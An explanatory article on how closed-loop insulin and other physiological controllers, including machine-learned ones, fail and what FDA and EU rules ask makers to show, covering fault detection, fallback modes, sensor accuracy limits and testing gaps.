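A study that follows a known group of people can calculate a rate. *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* followed children who used Omnipod 5, a conventional system. Their families and the study staff recorded about 0.36 device problems per child per month, or more than four a year. The wearable pump accounted for 72.2% of these problems and the glucose sensor for only 3.1%, or about one sensor problem per child every seven and a half years.

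That low figure probably leaves out most compression lows, since families would be likely to report a failed sensor but not one that read too low for 20 minutes because the child rolled onto it. The study also recorded 52 episodes of high glucose with ketones, an early warning of ketoacidosis, and the researchers judged 43 of them related or possibly related to the device. Only one child developed ketoacidosis, during a viral infection, and only one had severe hypoglycaemia, after taking a meal dose and then vomiting. According to the researchers, neither event came from a wrong automatic dose.

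Counts from routine clinics are much lower. *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* lists 36 adverse events among several hundred adults. Sensor failures, inaccurate readings and skin reactions made up 19 of them, and pump or infusion set failures another 8. If 435 adults used their systems for ten months each, 36 events amount to less than 0.01 per person per month, about one-fortieth of the rate of device problems in the Omnipod study. Adults may have fewer problems than toddlers, and the two studies counted different things, but much of the gap probably comes from how carefully people looked for problems. The English figures also group skin reactions with inaccurate readings, so they cannot show how often faulty data led to a wrong dose.

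Randomised trials add a comparison group. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* pooled six trials with 519 participants and found eight cases of ketoacidosis, seven of them in the groups with automated delivery. It gives a rate ratio of 2.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.13 to 4.42. That interval seems too narrow for so few cases. A common approximation for the standard error of the logarithm of a ratio between two counts is

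$$\sqrt{\frac17+\frac11}\approx1.07$$

With that standard error, an interval around 2.24 would run from about 0.3 to 18. The trials therefore give reason to suspect that pumps in automated systems add some risk of ketoacidosis, but they are far from conclusive. A likely cause would be a failed infusion set, which can happen with any pump, even when the controller has made no mistake.

### The failures least likely to produce a report

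Reports on AI devices have been even less informative. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's device reports for about 950 products that use AI or machine learning, and concluded that the present system cannot properly assess whether such devices are safe and effective. One reason is that its categories are better suited to broken parts than to changes in the patients a model is used on.

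When a controller fails because a patient is unlike those it was trained on, there may be no obvious sign to report, such as a cracked pump or a sensor that disagrees with a meter. For example, a learned controller might keep giving too little insulin to a person on steroids even though the sensor is accurate, the pump delivers every dose, and the software runs as its makers intended. If the person's glucose stays high for a week, both the patient and the doctor will probably blame the steroids, which are part of the cause, and nobody would have a reason to file a report about the controller.

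## What regulators ask makers to show

Once a device is on sale, users and doctors may never notice or report such a failure, so the evidence its maker must provide beforehand is very important. In the US, binding regulations cover glucose sensors and insulin controllers. The FDA also publishes non-binding guidance, and makers can meet the law in other ways.

### Hazards in the closed-loop guidance

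The FDA's 2023 guidance on closed-loop devices asks makers to estimate how much the response to the same dose varies between patients, and within one patient over time, under normal and worst-case conditions. It also asks them to allow for disturbances such as meals, movement and other drugs.

A second closed-loop device can also disturb the first. Suppose one controller gives propofol and another gives a vasopressor. If ketamine causes the first to give too much propofol, the second may correct the fall in blood pressure that would have alerted the anaesthetist.

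Hazards in the device include brief and persistent artefacts from motion and noise, insufficient sensor accuracy, lost communication, delays, and a pump that doesn't deliver the commanded dose. The FDA notes that a sensor can be accurate enough to use by itself but not as part of a closed loop. A controller may act within minutes on an odd reading that a person watching a display could check or wait out.

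Makers should find out how a sensor's accuracy changes across its range, when other drugs are present, and as its calibration drifts. If the sensor measures a stand-in for the quantity of interest, they should also find out how well the two match in the intended patients. For an oxygen controller, this means comparing oximeter readings with arterial oxygen, which could reveal the oximeter's error in people with darker skin.

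Some devices may also need to monitor their sensors during use and switch to a backup sensor or a fallback mode when they detect a fault or drift. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that part of this advice came from manufacturers. GE asked the FDA to add calibration drift to its list of sensor risks, and Medtronic asked it to add sensor failure. Detecting these problems is the hard part, and the guidance leaves the method to the maker.

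The FDA refers makers to IEC 60601-1-10 for much of the detail. This international standard for developing closed-loop controllers covers their analysis, design and testing, and its scope includes neural networks in both IEC (2007) and the amended edition, IEC (2020). Makers following the standard specify how the system should respond to a change. Suppose glucose starts at 200 mg/dL with a target of 110, dips to 92 and settles at 112. The overshoot is 18 mg/dL, or 20% of the intended change of 90, and the lasting deviation is 2 mg/dL. The standard also has clauses on disturbances, alarms, fallback modes and data logs.

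The FDA's guidance makes no specific recommendations on machine learning. The agency advises makers to discuss the design and test plan of a learned controller with it through the Q-Submission process, which provides feedback before a formal application. It does, however, ask them to describe the model, how they trained it and divided the data, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users. Makers still have to work out with the agency how to test a neural network on inputs that its training data did not cover.

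### Simulated patients, real hardware and animals

The FDA accepts that makers may not be able to test every relevant situation in animals or people. A simulated patient can replace or supplement some of those tests if the maker shows that the simulation is credible, which includes checking its predictions against data that weren't used to build it.

The model used to evaluate a controller should generally differ from the one used to design it. A simple model may be enough to design a model predictive controller, but the model used to test it should include more of the body's responses and interactions. Otherwise the test may leave out the same things the design did, such as the effect of an infection on insulin needs.

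In entirely virtual testing, the sensor, controller, pump and patient are all software, so the maker can run many combinations of faults and patients. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, only the patient is simulated:

1. The real controller commands the real pump.
2. Equipment measures what the pump delivers and passes the amount to the patient model.
3. The model calculates the effect on glucose.
4. A signal generator sends the result back in the form that the sensor would produce.

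Testing with physical equipment can reveal problems that idealised software simulations leave out, such as a slow pump or a processor that can't keep up. The equipment also adds its own errors and delays, which the maker should measure and allow for.

Hardware runs in real time, which limits the number of tests. Five settings with ten possible values each give 100,000 combinations. Testing each combination for one day would take a single pump 274 years, but a computer that simulates one day per second could do it in about 28 hours. Developers therefore need virtual tests to find the dangerous combinations and hardware tests to check them. Tandem's Control-IQ+ defect is an example of a dangerous combination, because it occurred only when there was a gap in the readings and glucose was above 255 mg/dL.

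Animal studies are meant to address factors that analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot. Makers should justify their choice of animal and explain how its responses, and the variation in them, differ from those of patients. Tests on young, healthy animals that are similar to one another could show that a pump and sensor work in a living body, but would provide little evidence about a frail 85-year-old.

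### What a device does after it detects a fault

A closed-loop device enters a fallback mode when it detects a fault and stops normal operation. Typical triggers are a disconnected sensor, poor signal quality, lost communication or a pump failure. The FDA also recommends that makers plan for disturbances in the patient that prevent the controller from working as intended.

The device can hold its last setting, change to a preset one, stop treatment or hand control to a person. The safe choice depends on the treatment and on who is nearby.

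| Response | Insulin | Propofol anaesthesia | Ventilation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the last setting | Dangerous if it was a large correction | Often reasonable for a few minutes in a stable patient, but not during a large starting dose | Often reasonable for a short time |
| Use a preset setting | The person's usual background rate is often suitable | The right rate varies with the patient and the stage of surgery | Preset breaths can keep the patient alive |
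| Stop | Tolerable for a short time, then a risk of ketoacidosis | The patient may wake during surgery | Can be fatal within minutes if the patient cannot breathe unaided |
| Hand over control | The user may be asleep | An anaesthetist should be present | Staff may be with another patient |

Suppose a sensor fails after the controller has raised a person's insulin from 0.75 to 3 units an hour. Holding that rate for two hours would deliver 4.5 extra units. If one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the extra insulin could lower it by 225 mg/dL. Returning to 0.75 units an hour avoids this, though even that rate may be too high if glucose was already falling.

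The Omnipod 5, a conventional system, uses a cautious form of the preset dose. According to a clearance summary reproduced by Innolitics, the system enters a limited mode after 20 minutes without sensor data or while a new sensor warms up. In this mode it gives no more than the preprogrammed background insulin. Full automatic control resumes when a valid reading arrives. In 20 minutes the system would miss four readings, and glucose falling by 2 mg/dL a minute would drop by 40 mg/dL. A shorter limit would reduce the risk of missing such a drop but would interrupt automatic control more often for harmless gaps.

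A ventilator's fallback has to set the oxygen level as well as the breaths. Giving an adult extra oxygen for a few minutes is usually safer than giving too little. The choice is harder for a premature baby, because excess oxygen can damage the developing eyes. The FDA advises makers to limit what a controller can deliver even in normal operation. For example, a machine delivering oxygen and anaesthetic gas should never supply less than 21% oxygen, the share in air.

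Every fallback mode depends on detecting the fault, so a false glucose reading of 190 mg/dL that passes all the checks won't trigger one. A false alarm can also put a device in a worse state than before, as when the Tandem Mobi's mistaken blockage alarms stopped insulin delivery.

### Handing control to someone who has stopped watching

Handing over control works only if the person can respond before the patient comes to harm:

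$$t_{\text{detect}}+t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{act}}<t_{\text{harm}}$$

The four times are how long the device takes to detect the fault, how long the person takes to notice the alarm, how long the response takes, and how long the patient can safely wait. An anaesthetist beside the patient may notice the alarm within seconds. If an insulin pump stops at midnight and its user sleeps through the alarm until seven, noticing it alone takes seven hours.

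The FDA warns that automation can slow a user's response. A user who trusts the device may check it less often, which the FDA's guidance calls complacency. The user may also accept the device's information without verifying it (automation bias), lose track of the patient's condition, or get out of practice at making decisions manually.

Even a working controller can hide signs that a patient is deteriorating. Suppose a patient is bleeding internally, and a controller keeps blood pressure at its target by steadily raising the vasopressor dose. The blood-pressure alarm doesn't sound because the pressure is normal. Without the controller, the falling pressure or the need to change the dose would have alerted someone. The FDA therefore recommends displaying current and past doses, with alarms where necessary.

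When control passes to a person, the device should show why it switched, the recent vital signs, and the amount of drug given. It also needs information from the user before it resumes. For example, a person may inject 3 units of insulin with a pen while the pump is off. If the controller has no record of that dose and glucose is 150 mg/dL above target an hour later, it may give another 3 units while most of the first dose has yet to act.

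Training should let users practise with failed automation and missing alarms, so that they learn how easily their attention drifts. If the instructions rely on a user to spot danger and intervene, the maker should provide test results showing that this safeguard is adequate. Some user errors appear only in real use, so the FDA also recommends recording how users respond to faults and fallback modes during clinical studies. These studies would need to include enough faults to measure those responses.

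### Accuracy limits for glucose sensors

The US has binding "special controls" for glucose sensors that send readings to other devices, including insulin controllers. The FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) requires makers to compare CGM readings from adults with laboratory blood measurements. The minimum shares are:

| CGM reading | Within the narrower limit | Within the wider limit |
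|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | More than 85% within 15 mg/dL | More than 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | More than 70% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | More than 80% within 15% | More than 99% within 40% |

Across the whole range, more than 87% of readings must be within 20% of the blood value. All these minimums apply to the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval, so the share measured in the study must be somewhat higher. Even if every reading were independent and fell within the 40% limit, a study would need 299 readings to show that the true share is above 99%.

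The rule forbids any reading below 70 mg/dL when blood glucose is above 180, and any reading above 180 when blood glucose is below 70. It also limits false trends. When blood glucose is falling faster than 2 mg/dL a minute, at most 1% of readings may show a rise of more than 1 mg/dL a minute, and the same limit applies in the other direction.

These requirements are demanding, but they still allow rare dangerous errors. A reading of 190 mg/dL when the true value is 110 is off by 73%, which the rule permits if such errors are rare enough. The limits also apply to combined readings from many people. If one sensor in 200 always read 80 mg/dL too high, it would put at most 0.5% of all readings outside the 40% limit. The study could still pass if the other sensors made few large errors, although that one sensor could kill someone using automated insulin.

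The rule also covers causes of error that an average may miss. Makers must show that their sensors perform acceptably with the drugs and supplements users are likely to take. Gaps in the data must not stop connected devices from working as intended. Makers also need evidence that the sensors are similarly accurate in children, or an acceptable reason for not collecting it. They must check manufactured sensors before release, a step meant to catch faults like the one on Abbott's production line.

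### Fault handling for insulin controllers

The corresponding rule for controllers came from the FDA's 2019 review of Tandem's Control-IQ, a conventional system. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) applies to this type of device regardless of how the maker produced the dosing rule. The controller may normally take glucose readings only from sensors that meet the rule above.

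Makers must show that treatment stays safe when communication fails and when it returns. The return matters because the controller has to restart from an incomplete history. The Control-IQ+ defect arose in that situation.

The controller must also operate safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. This requirement covers an impossible glucose reading of 2,000 mg/dL, but not a false reading of 190 mg/dL, which is within any reasonable bounds. A log must record commands, alarms, malfunctions and lost connections, which helps investigators find out why the pump gave a particular dose.

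The clinical data must represent the intended users and realistic conditions. The FDA can also require data collection after release to look for harms too rare to show up in a trial. Unlike the sensor rule, the controller rule sets no numerical standard for performance, and the FDA decides what is appropriate for each device. This flexibility suits very different designs, but the regulation doesn't specify how well a controller must handle a falsely high sensor reading or an unfamiliar patient.

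### AI software that changes, or whose patients change

In January 2025 the FDA published more specific draft advice on AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It warns that performance can change when the inputs in use differ from those in development, a difference it calls data drift, and that users may not notice the change.

The draft recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and says three or more geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends that makers report results for subgroups, because a good average can hide poor performance in one of them. Makers should process test data only as the finished device would. For example, if a developer deletes extreme values before testing, the device should reject those values too.

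The AI draft says makers should describe any checks on input quality and, where the risk warrants it, test how well the model copes with foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use. It also refers makers of closed-loop devices to the 2023 guidance. The two documents together cover more of the problem than either does alone, but the AI draft was written for many kinds of software, including programs that read medical images, and a test on stored images can't show how a controller's doses change its next inputs.

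HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices* quotes the draft's advice that makers should generally have a plan to monitor performance after release and respond to changes. A plan that tracks only averages could miss a serious problem. If 1% of users lose 30 percentage points of time in range after starting steroids, the average over all users falls by 0.3 points. A maker that calculates time in range from the controller's own CGM could also miss a sensor bias, because the controller brings the false reading to its target. Finger-stick results and hospital admissions would be a more independent check.

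This advice is not yet final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put it on the agency's second-priority list. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the FDA moved finishing it to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026. Guidance on pulse oximeters, whose errors can cause a ventilator to respond wrongly, is on the second list.

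The FDA's current guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final. Such a plan describes the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can introduce the covered changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

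A maker might use such a plan to retrain a neural network whenever a supplier releases a new sensor model, with a fixed set of safety tests that every version must pass. Users would then spend less time with a controller fitted to the old sensor. However, the plan does not detect drift, and a version retrained on recent users may do better on average but worse in a rare situation that the older data contained. The safety tests should therefore include the old rare cases as well as recent data.

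### The EU's robustness duty

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. It lists backup and fail-safe plans as possible ways to achieve this, and a controller's fallback mode would qualify. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort its later inputs. An insulin controller that learned from its own dosing records could have this problem, because the records would contain few results from doses it no longer gave.

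The EU AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale. EU device law puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, so a learned insulin controller would count as high-risk. A PID controller with a rule written entirely by hand probably falls outside the Act's definition of AI, but device law still applies to it.

The robustness duty does not yet apply to these devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus had postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The later date is a year after the original deadline. The phrase "as resilient as possible" is also hard to test without a more exact standard, because it could mean handling a 30-minute gap in the readings or a sensor that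 is wrong all night.

### How the tests of learned controllers compare

Published tests of learned controllers cover only part of what regulators ask for. Most were done for research rather than for an application to sell a device, so they did not have to meet these requirements. Makers may also give regulators unpublished test results.

| What regulators ask for | A published test | What it left out |
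|---|---|---|
| A patient model for evaluation that differs from the design model | Kwon and colleagues tested a shield on unseen virtual patients | The forecaster and the test patients came from the same simulator |
| Tests with foreseeable sensor faults | Emerson and colleagues simulated gaps and compression lows | Falsely high readings, drift and gaps longer than 30 minutes |
| Clinical data that represent the intended users | NAP controlled insulin for 15 adults | People with recent severe lows or ketoacidosis |
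| Evidence that users can intervene safely | Ying and colleagues counted how often doctors accepted the software's advice | Whether the doctors would catch a dangerous recommendation |

Developers could fill several of these gaps without risk to patients. They could connect NAP's network to a real pump and a simulated patient from a different simulator, then introduce a falsely high glucose reading, a long loss of sensor data or a course of steroids. They could also combine these, since a sensor can fail while its wearer is ill. The tests would show whether the network gives a dangerous dose and whether the device enters its fallback mode in time.

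The patient on steroids is the hardest case for the present requirements. Representative data help if the maker includes such patients, but fault detection doesn't help. The FDA suggests warning users when a device delivers its maximum dose for longer than expected without reaching the target. That warning could work for a conventional controller, which keeps raising insulin while glucose stays high. A learned controller might never reach the maximum, because it was trained on people who needed less insulin. A better trigger would be glucose that stays well above the controller's forecast for several hours.
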